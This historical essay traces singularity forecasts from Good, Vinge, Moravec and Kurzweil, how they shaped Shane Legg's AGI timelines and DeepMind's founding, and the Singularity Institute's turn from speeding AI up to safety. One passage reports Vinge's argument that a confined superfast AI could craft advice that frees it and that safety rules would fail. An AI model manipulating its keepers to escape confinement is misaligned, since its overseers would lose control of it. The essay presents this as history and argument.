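# How singularity forecasts helped recruit the founders and funders of AI laboratories

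## What were singularity forecasts, and how did AI researchers regard them before 2010?

A singularity forecast is a prediction of when machines will match human intelligence, based mainly on the growth of computing power. The forecaster estimates how much computation a human brain performs, plots how fast computers get cheaper, and finds the year when an affordable machine could do as much. The forecaster expects the singularity soon afterwards, when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made such forecasts famous with books in 1999 and 2005. He predicted human-level machine intelligence in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

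Most AI researchers of the time thought little of these dates. A few readers took them seriously enough to change careers or put up money, and some of them later founded or funded companies that build advanced AI. The clearest case is DeepMind, the London laboratory founded in 2010 by Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman and now owned by Google. Legg told TIME that he arrived at his own forecast after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book. People disagree about how much this influence sped up AI, and about what it implies for those who now publish forecasts as warnings.

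Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, given as a date or a probability distribution. In a 2011 interview on the website LessWrong, for example, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028.

People still disagree about what would count as AGI, so two people can give different timelines even if they agree about what the machines can do. Legg has more recently used the term for a system that beats typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks people typically do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that this changes the meaning he and Legg had discussed in public a year earlier. Measurement has not settled the disagreement. A framework by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and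 others divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains, and the most capable system they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 57% (Fortune, 2026).

### From Good to Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good set out the core argument in the mid-1960s. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

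That reasoning does not yield a date, but Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, named the singularity and described it as a cause for alarm. His first printed piece on it appeared in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He presented the essay that people cite, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In it he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if this happened before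 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also listed several routes besides AI, such as computer networks that "wake up" and people who become superhuman through close links with their machines.

Vinge meant his forecast as a warning. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and argued that the obvious precautions would fail. A confined mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to think up advice that would incidentally set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. Legal bans would only ensure that someone else developed the technology first.

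Vinge also took seriously the arguments against a singularity. At a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, most participants accepted that computer hardware would equal the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold gap closes in about 15 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 50, if the trend lasts that long. Vinge thought that if the gap was that large, the trend would end before closing it, and the singularity might never come.

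The hardware estimates used most often were those of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started from the retina, nervous tissue that does a job similar to that of existing robot vision programs. By his reckoning, the retina makes a million detections of edges or motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions per second.

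Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess chips did work equivalent to about one-thirtieth of that estimate, which fits if a human champion can apply about one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since Moravec had no independent way to determine how much of a champion's brainpower goes to chess.

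Computers able to deliver 100 trillion instructions per second for around $1,000 would appear in the 2020s, he concluded. He had given other answers before. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, went back over them:

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine he had in mind | When it would exist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, after an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme | In about 10 years |
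| End of the 1970s | No new figure | A supercomputer, with the effort that went into weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The early dates slipped because nobody paid for the Apollo-scale effort they depended on. After that the date stayed the same, even though his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain grew tenfold and the budget shrank tenfold, because computing had become cheaper faster than he expected. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a tenfold error in that estimate shifts this kind of forecast by only about five years.

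Forecasts of AGI based on computer prices could also be wrong because they rest on the assumption that hardware is what AI lacks. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, held that existing computers were already fast enough and that AI was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. If so, computer prices can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. Moravec replied that programs for reading print, recognising speech and steering vehicles had improved about as fast as researchers' computers had.

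In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether, if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace, one could speed AI up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec was cautious about inferring AGI dates from hardware dates. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines of this power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some two decades after they became cheap.

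Kurzweil brought the same style of extrapolation to a mass readership. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a bestseller, base their forecasts on exponential growth in computing. Both are optimistic, predicting that people would merge with their machines and benefit from it. Kurzweil used the word "singularitarian" for a reader who understood the singularity and had thought through what it meant for his or her own life.

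### Why most researchers kept away

Human-level machine intelligence was the field's original aim. McCarthy coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts that McCarthy wrote it with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They proposed to describe intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, progress towards that goal was elusive in the following decades, while programs for particular tasks such as playing chess or making medical diagnoses did much better. Meanwhile, funders lost patience and cut AI research back in the mid-1970s and again around 1990, periods that researchers call "AI winters".

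By the 1990s, a researcher who predicted human-level AI in thirty years was repeating a forecast that had already failed. Vinge acknowledged this in his essay, citing the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making this claim for thirty years. Moravec opened his 1999 article by admitting that robotics had almost completely failed to meet its early predictions.

Researchers also had professional reasons to avoid the subject. Ben Goertzel, who had wanted to build general intelligence since his teens, took his doctorate in mathematics because the computer science departments of the 1980s worked on narrow AI. He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that many researchers shared his ambition, and some had projects under way, but kept quiet to protect their reputations. Goertzel was promoting the field when he said this, and his evidence came from people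 who attended his own meetings. Legg's experience supports his account, though. According to TIME, most AI researchers dismissed Legg's forecast until 2023, and he recalls that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, thought him "pretty crazy".

AI researchers did sometimes discuss these forecasts openly. In 2007 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published Goertzel's reply to Kurzweil's second book and to Drew McDermott's critique of it, according to a summary by Proulx (2007). The nearest thing to an official view came two years later, from a panel on AI's long-term future. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, convened the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants,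 including established AI researchers such as Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism among the panel's members about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. They named Kurzweil's writings as perhaps the best expression of the utopian outlook. Some members suggested explaining to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The panel had met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. The chairs played down the parallel because the biologists had faced a sudden new capability, whereas AI scientists openly described their own progress as somewhat disappointing.

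The panel did want more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Horvitz and Selman's interim report gives no argument for the panel's views, no rival date and no discussion of the hardware estimates, so it is better evidence of what leading researchers believed than of whether they had good reasons. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist. He wrote that five years after the panel, a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

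### The few who kept the goal

Around 2002 Goertzel began to think that attitudes were about to shift. He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book by researchers who still aimed at general intelligence. Its working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy everyone else in the field, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not much like it, but he preferred it to Kurzweil's term, "strong AI". He explains in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that "strong AI" seemed rude to other researchers because it implied that their programs were weak, even those that could beat chess grandmasters. The philosopher John Searle had also already used the phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds. The book came out in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*.

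Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the term "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about the future of war. Gubrud warned that AGI and molecular manufacturing might arrive within the first few decades of the new century, with consequences far beyond what the Pentagon was planning for. Legg came up with the term independently, for a book that Goertzel hoped would help him find money and collaborators.

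Goertzel said openly that he wanted funding. He worked with Bruce Klein, a futurist interested mainly in human immortality, and persuaded him that AGI systems could solve the biology of ageing. Klein tried to raise funds for Goertzel's research, found investors hard to persuade, and decided that AGI needed a better reputation first. In 2006 they held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, largely at Klein's expense. The first full AGI conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008, and the series has run every year since. AAAI sponsored the early meetings, even as its own panel was doubting the singularity, and Kurzweil sponsored those from 2009 to 2012. Goertzel believes that this work had a serious impact but grants that nobody can measure it, because nobody knows how the field would have developed without it.

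### What a forecast is for

Forecasters had different aims, and readers could respond in ways they did not intend. Moravec wanted mostly to inform, and he says that by the 1980s he had set out to present his reasoning more dispassionately. Kurzweil wanted to excite readers. Vinge wanted to warn them, arguing that superhuman machine intelligence was coming, that it might end the human era, and that a ban would only hand it to someone else. A reader who accepted all of this could reasonably decide to be the one who builds it.

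Readers of these books and essays responded differently. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, and say their organisation, the Singularity Institute, aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from one. Legg read Kurzweil's book while working as a software engineer, believed the forecast, and returned to university in 2003 to study AI. In 2010 he helped found DeepMind.

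## How were the dates worked out, and why did Shane Legg act on them?

Kurzweil's forecast starts from an estimate of the human brain's computing power. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with about 1,000 connections to other neurons, and each connection performs about 200 calculations a second. That makes 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations a second. Kurzweil published this calculation in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (1992), a column for *Library Journal*, seven years before the book that Legg read. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), in *Scientific American*, he gave the same total but said it came from brain regions that researchers had already simulated.

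Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate that the brain performs 100 trillion calculations a second, 200 times fewer than Kurzweil's figure. Kurzweil's is higher partly because he counted every connection in the brain as working at once.

The second step is to find the year when a cheap computer would match the brain. In 1992 Kurzweil started from the Ricoh RN100, a specialised computer for running neural networks, which are programs built from simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. It handled 128 million connections a second, making it about 150 million times slower than the brain. He assumed that the number of computing elements in such a machine and the speed of each element would both double every eighteen months. Its power would then quadruple in that time and grow a thousandfold in seven and a half years. At that rate a personal computer would match the brain's speed in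 2012 and its memory in 2019.

The date depends heavily on the growth rate. Closing a 150-million-fold gap takes about 27 doublings, or 20 years if computing power quadruples every eighteen months. If it only doubles in that time, closing the gap takes about 41 years and the date becomes 2033.

Kurzweil (2001) presented a fuller growth curve in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotting the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but his points curved upwards, so he concluded that the growth rate was itself growing.

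Kurzweil's own figures give a rough version of the date. He wrote that the computing speed $1,000 could buy rose by a million instructions per second each day. If that speed was also doubling every year, it was about 500 million instructions per second. Reaching 2 × 10¹⁶ takes about 25 more doublings, counting one instruction as one calculation, so at one doubling a year a $1,000 computer matches the brain in 2026, or sooner if the doublings keep getting quicker. A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way's *Ray Kurzweil* (2004), a blog post, lists the essay's forecast as 2023. In the Scientific American article, Kurzweil put it at around 2020.

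As with Moravec's forecasts, a wrong estimate for the brain moves the date only modestly. Kurzweil told an audience in 2000 that even a billionfold error would delay it by only a quarter of a century. But this holds only if the growth continues, and he expected chipmakers to be unable to shrink transistors further by about 2019, when their parts would be a few atoms wide. He pointed out that computing had already moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits without the growth stopping, and he expected engineers to find another technology. He also argued for a general law that any evolutionary process, whether of life on Earth or of machines, speeds up because it uses its latest products to make the next ones.

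Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested both claims by asking whether they would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. The general law did badly, because a few more meteor strikes could have delayed life by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have stopped European technology before the Renaissance. They found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the law, and suggested reading it as a literary device. The narrower claim about computers did well, since it is hard to imagine the last fifty years of technological civilisation without exponential growth in computing.

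### The missing software

The multiplication leaves out algorithms, so it does not answer McCarthy's objection that AI was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Kurzweil himself wrote in 1992 that a machine's organisation mattered at least as much as its capacity, and that an artificial network would need to learn, as a person does for a couple of decades. In the Scientific American article he called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" and said the software was more important. He expected the software to be largely mastered by 2029, nine years after the hardware.

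His plan for getting the software was to copy the brain. Researchers could slice and scan a frozen brain, improve the scanners that work on living people, and eventually send microscopic robots through the bloodstream to map the connections. He expected scanning to improve exponentially too. But the 2029 date rests on his judgement of how fast neuroscientists will come to understand what they scan, and he had no data on that comparable to his record of 49 machines.

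In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil recalled that when his 1999 book came out, people had doubted that the hardware would be powerful enough. Three years later, he said, far fewer did, and the remaining doubts were about software. He also called the software question the more controversial one in Edge's *The Singularity*.

His record on shorter-range predictions is mixed. The 1999 book made many predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and his co-authors split into 172 separate statements. Nine volunteers judged them in random order, allowing two extra years, and produced 531 verdicts:

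| Verdict | Share of verdicts |
| --- | --- |
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Could not classify | 11% |

Armstrong and colleagues were impressed that 42% of Kurzweil's predictions were true or weakly true, because many were quite specific. They were less impressed by how he assessed his own record. Reviews he commissioned scored him at 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical chapter on him, reports that in 2010 he put his accuracy at 86%. Armstrong's team concluded that his trend lines deserve more trust than his judgement, but the date for intelligent software depends mostly on his judgement.

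### What Legg took from the book

Legg read the book in about 2001. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had been persuaded by Kurzweil's claims that computing power would keep growing exponentially for some decades and that the amount of data in the world would also grow exponentially. The transcript is in Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*.

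The rest of Legg's argument was about incentives. If computing and data become abundant, an algorithm that can use ever more of both becomes more valuable, so more people look for one. A better algorithm then makes the computing and data more valuable, which draws in more investment. Legg thought it very likely that researchers would find such algorithms. If they did, the trends suggested that in the 2020s they could train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He expected big things to start happening then, and AGI to follow eventually.

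This improves on Kurzweil's calculation because it gives a reason to expect the missing software. It is weaker on timing, since strong demand for an algorithm is a poor guide to how long it will take to find. Legg was speaking in 2023, when language models trained on huge amounts of text had made this route look obvious. In a long 2009 post about his forecast, he discussed computing power and algorithms but never mentioned the growth of data. I'd be cautious about treating the 2023 version as a full record of what he thought in 2001.

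Legg had other influences besides Kurzweil. Through Goertzel, his former employer, he already knew people who were trying to build general intelligence. According to TIME, the PhD he began in 2003 was under Marcus Hutter at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland.

Hutter had designed AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. It combines a perfect method for predicting what comes next with a search through possible actions and a reward to aim for. No computer can run AIXI, because its prediction method is uncomputable, but the design suggests that prediction is the hard part of building an intelligent agent. If so, someone who builds a very good predictor has done much of the work of building AGI. Legg told Patel that he thinks language models support this view.

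His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence for any agent. An agent scores well if it succeeds in many environments, with simpler environments counting for more. An environment is simpler if a shorter program can describe it. If the shortest such program is K bits long, the environment gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so one whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The length also depends on which computer runs the program, and the theory gives no rule for choosing one. Legg has since dealt with this by taking human intelligence in a human environment as the reference point.

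The thesis won him a prize, and he also received $10,000 from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Both came after he had changed careers, so they can't explain the change, though they may have encouraged him to continue.

### The forecast of December 2009

By 2009 Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London. He reviewed his predictions on his blog every year, and *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) gave the most detailed account of how he reached his date.

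He began with a graph of the fastest supercomputers of the past 50 years. Their speed is measured in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations they perform each second. He predicted that the trend would roughly hold for another decade and reach 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 2020, with 10²⁰ coming before 2030 even if growth slowed. IBM was already discussing how to build a 10¹⁸ FLOPS machine. He had doubted Kurzweil's claim that the growth rate was itself increasing, but he now saw some evidence for it in the data, though he didn't expect the acceleration to last much longer.

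IBM was due to finish a 20-petaFLOPS machine in a little over a year. Its speed would be 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, exactly Kurzweil's estimate for the brain. A desktop computer with two good graphics cards already reached about 10¹³ on one kind of calculation, and that speed would have to double eleven times to match Kurzweil's figure. Legg had also read that such cards could train deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, about 100 times faster than ordinary processors.

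He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle to AGI, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. More computing power would still help, because researchers could test ideas faster and use less efficient algorithms.

Legg looked to neuroscience for the algorithms, having spent much of the year learning it. He thought the brain looked like a sensible design for an AGI. One part of it learns from reward, by methods similar to those AI researchers were already using, and experts told him they had a pretty good idea of how it worked. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, was the hard part, and he did not expect neuroscientists to help much with it for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine learning researchers would build models good enough to do its job.

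For ten years, Legg had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and he added that sceptics would deny it when it happened. This time he spread his probability over a range of years. His most likely year (the mode) was still 2025, but his average (the mean) was 2028 because he gave a fair amount of probability to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

Legg does not derive these years from the earlier steps in the post. The hardware argument supports the claim that AGI is possible soon, and the neuroscience supports an estimate of ten years for one component. He had his central date before he did either piece of work.

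### "50% by 2028"

In 2009 Legg called 2028 his mean estimate for the arrival of AGI. People often say, as the website Frontier Voices does, that he has given a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 ever since. That isn't quite the same, because a 50% chance by 2028 would make 2028 his median, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

| When | What he was forecasting | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
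| About 2001 until 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | 2025 |
| December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% between 2018 and 2036 |
| 2011 interview | Human-level machine intelligence, if no catastrophe halts progress | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| 2023 | A machine that can do the cognitive things people typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | "Minimal AGI" | 50% by 2028 |

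The middle of the range changed little. At the end of 2011 Legg described his forecast as log-normal, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates, and kept the mode at 2025 and the mean at 2028. The median of such a curve lies between the two, at about 2027. The late dates changed much more. In 2009 he gave AGI at most a 10% chance of arriving after 2036, but in the 2011 interview he gave it a 10% chance of arriving after 2050.

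In the same 2011 post, he also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that learns basic vision, hearing, movement and language and can solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that handles images, text, video games and robot control, appeared in 2022. If Gato counts, his prediction was about three years too early.

His latest statement came in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, which Frontier Voices dates to December 2025. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that by minimal AGI he means a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. To test for minimal AGI, he proposes giving a system a broad set of human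 tasks. If it passes them all, teams of people with full access to its workings would spend months looking for a weakness.

Someone who adopted Legg's 2009 distribution and then saw 2025 end without AGI should have moved the median later, to around 2030 on the log-normal curve. By staying at 2028, Legg was predicting AGI sooner than his old forecast implied. That may be reasonable, given how much AI improved in the meantime. Some of the difference may also come from how the target was defined, because a reader in 2009 could have taken "roughly human level" to mean something more demanding than minimal AGI.

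### How much was such a date worth?

When Legg made his forecasts, nobody had good evidence that people could predict AGI. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 published predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range, and marked the forecaster as expert or non-expert.

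The experts often disagreed by fifty years. Of their 62 predictions, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The pattern was similar among the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise helped.

They also tested a popular joke that AI researchers predict AI will come just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it, so the joke isn't true.

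The poor performance did not surprise Armstrong and Sotala. Experts tend to be good at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on, but nobody gets feedback on predictions of when a new kind of machine will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish predictions about "grind", meaning steady work and money, from predictions about insight. Project managers estimate grind quite well, but hardly anyone tries to predict when a mathematician will prove a famous conjecture, which takes insight. People who predict AI directly from computer power treat it as grind, often without showing that no new insight is needed.

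The study covers few predictions, and one person assigned each a single year, sometimes from a phrase as loose as "within thirty years". If new predictions resemble old failed ones, that is a reason to widen the range of dates, but it doesn't show that any particular new prediction is wrong. It also doesn't support people who were sure AGI was centuries away, since they had no better method.

Legg's forecast fits the suspicious pattern closely. In 2001 his date was 24 years away, and in 2009 his mode was 16 years away and his mean 19. He did some things that Armstrong and Sotala recommend, such as breaking the problem into parts, asking specialists about one part and stating a range. But he still had to guess when somebody would have the insight needed to work out a substitute for the cortex.

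### A date within a working life

Legg was 49 when TIME profiled him in 2023, so he was in his late twenties when he read Kurzweil. If AGI came in 2025, he would be about 51. He could finish a doctorate and still have well over fifteen years to work on the problem. Even in 2036, the end of his 2009 range, he would be only about 62. Moravec expected robots to begin to rival people by 2050, when Legg would be in his mid-seventies.

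I think the date mattered mainly because it let people plan. Someone who believes AGI will probably arrive in 24 years can work out what to study and by when, while someone who believes only that it is possible eventually has no particular reason to leave a job for it this year. A date five years away would have left no time to retrain. Armstrong and Sotala mention a cynical explanation for the popularity of dates about twenty years away, which is that the forecaster gets credit for working on something important and won't be proved wrong soon. That interval also suits a young reader who needs to change fields.

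The date alone can't have been enough, since Kurzweil had many readers and very few of them started AI laboratories. Legg could already program and knew Goertzel. The evidence about his motives is mostly his own testimony, given after DeepMind had succeeded, and nobody interviews the readers who enrolled on a doctorate but had no later success.

Legg continued to treat the forecast as something that should affect what people do. When he interviewed applicants at DeepMind, he talked about how soon AGI might come and what risks it might bring. He told TIME that many people found this "completely bonkers", and that he wanted to see how comfortable applicants were with it.

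In the 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, ahead of engineered diseases. He said that serious study of the risk would remain a fringe activity until people thought human-level AI might arrive in their lifetimes. He also worried that by the time mainstream researchers were concerned, large companies and governments might be secretly panicking, which could start an arms race.

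## Who ran the Singularity Summit, and did they want to speed AI up?

In August 2010, the year they founded DeepMind, Legg and Demis Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. The Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit, ran this conference every year from 2006 to 2012. The institute began with the aim of speeding AI up, but by 2010 its stated purpose was to make advanced AI safe. If the summit helped anyone build AI sooner, the institute's leaders in 2010 largely didn't intend it, though some of their speakers never gave up the original aim.

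### The plan of January 2000

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI who never attended college, was 20 when he set out to bring about the singularity. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and redesigns itself until it surpasses human ability. This would be the kind of intelligence explosion that Good had described. On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky told a mailing list, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010."

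The date was a deadline rather than a forecast, and Yudkowsky would have preferred 2005. He thought that nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity and that a superhuman AI could prevent this if it came first.

He thought a private team would be too slow, so he planned to start an AI industry. Volunteers would write the core software and give it away, as programmers had done with Linux, and companies would build on it. He expected the first useful product to be AI that helps programmers write and debug code, because businesses spent so much on software that they would pay to make it cheaper.

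The plan needed "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley", and Yudkowsky thought they could be won over through publicity or private conversation. He ruled out venture capital because an investor would want to own the design and a start-up would take too long. Instead, a nonprofit would look for at least one donor wealthy enough to end its money worries. He thought $100,000 to $1 million would pay for a couple of developers, about $10 million would pay for full teams and conventions, and $100 million or more should definitely be enough to reach the singularity.

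At this stage Yudkowsky openly wanted to speed AI up, and he saw caution as a threat to all this. He was ready to oppose AI regulation, and to evade it if it passed. His "nightmare scenario" was a board of funders who lost their nerve when the AI was nearly ready, or who insisted on unworkable rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories.

### When the aim changed

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He soon marked much of his plan as obsolete because he had come to think that a small private team could build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had expected. An industry might therefore be unnecessary, though he kept it as a fallback. Safety was not the reason for the change.

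By 2001 the institute was combining its original goal with a concern for safety. When it announced that it could accept tax-deductible donations, it gave its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by building the first superhuman AI (the announcement survives as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*). It was also starting to promote "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent goals, to other AI projects. That June, Yudkowsky (2001), who still meant to build a superhuman mind, asked in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* whether such a mind would benefit the world and how to design one that would.

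Yudkowsky dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, if they had worked at all, they would have been catastrophic. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains why noticing the problem in 2001 had not made him stop. He had believed, without quite thinking it through, that the future could not really go wrong. He had also been reluctant to admit he wasn't ready to write code, because people in the AGI field lose status by doing so. He now decided not to go ahead until he knew it was safe.

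He wrote this six years after the event, but other evidence fits it. In 2003 the institute cancelled Flare, a programming language it had been developing for AI work. On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

The institute came to argue that AGI would be dangerous by default. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell summarised the argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). By his summary, the institute held that the things people value are a tiny subset of the goals a machine could have, so an AGI will have bad goals unless its designers take great care to give it good ones. Somebody therefore needs to work out how to specify good goals before anyone builds the first powerful AGI. Karnofsky thought the argument skipped important steps and relied on unjustified assumptions.

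Legg raised a practical objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. He argued that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a project that solved friendliness first was unlikely to build AGI before others did. Another reader replied that there was no point in building AGI sooner without knowing that the outcome would be good. Two years later Legg helped start a company to build AGI.

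The institute's official purpose changed more slowly than Yudkowsky's views did:

| Years | Purpose the institute gave on its tax forms |
| --- | --- |
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe AGI that can modify itself, and foster a research community for AGI and for safe, friendly AI |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, foster research on safe AGI, and improve humanity's chance of surviving new technology |
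| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build it "as necessary" |

During the summit years, the institute even paid for a project to make AI systems more powerful. It made Goertzel its director of research in 2007, and in 2008 its grant helped found OpenCog, his open-source attempt at general intelligence. Google funded eleven interns to work on OpenCog that summer.

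Goertzel did not share his employer's fears. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, he complained that he had looked through everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for them. He stepped down as research director in 2010, after the institute lost interest in OpenCog.

By February 2011 the institute was wary of helping other AI projects. Its staff told Karnofsky (2011) that they wanted friendly AI to exist before unfriendly AI, and that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could work directly against that goal. They had not given up on building AGI themselves, and expected the project to cost several million dollars a year once they had the right theory and team.

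### The seven summits

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, under Tyler Emerson, its executive director. Within a year it had found the kind of wealthy donor Yudkowsky's plan called for. Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist and co-founder of PayPal, matched other people's donations in a fundraising drive and joined its board of advisers in February 2006. That May he, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University.

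| Date | Place | Some of the speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2006 | Stanford | Philosopher Nick Bostrom, roboticist Sebastian Thrun, environmentalist Bill McKibben |
| September 2007 | San Francisco | Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig of Google, venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson |
| October 2008 | San Jose | Vernor Vinge, Justin Rattner of Intel, science journalist John Horgan |
| October 2009 | New York | Marcus Hutter, Gary Marcus, philosopher David Chalmers |
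| August 2010 | San Francisco | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski |
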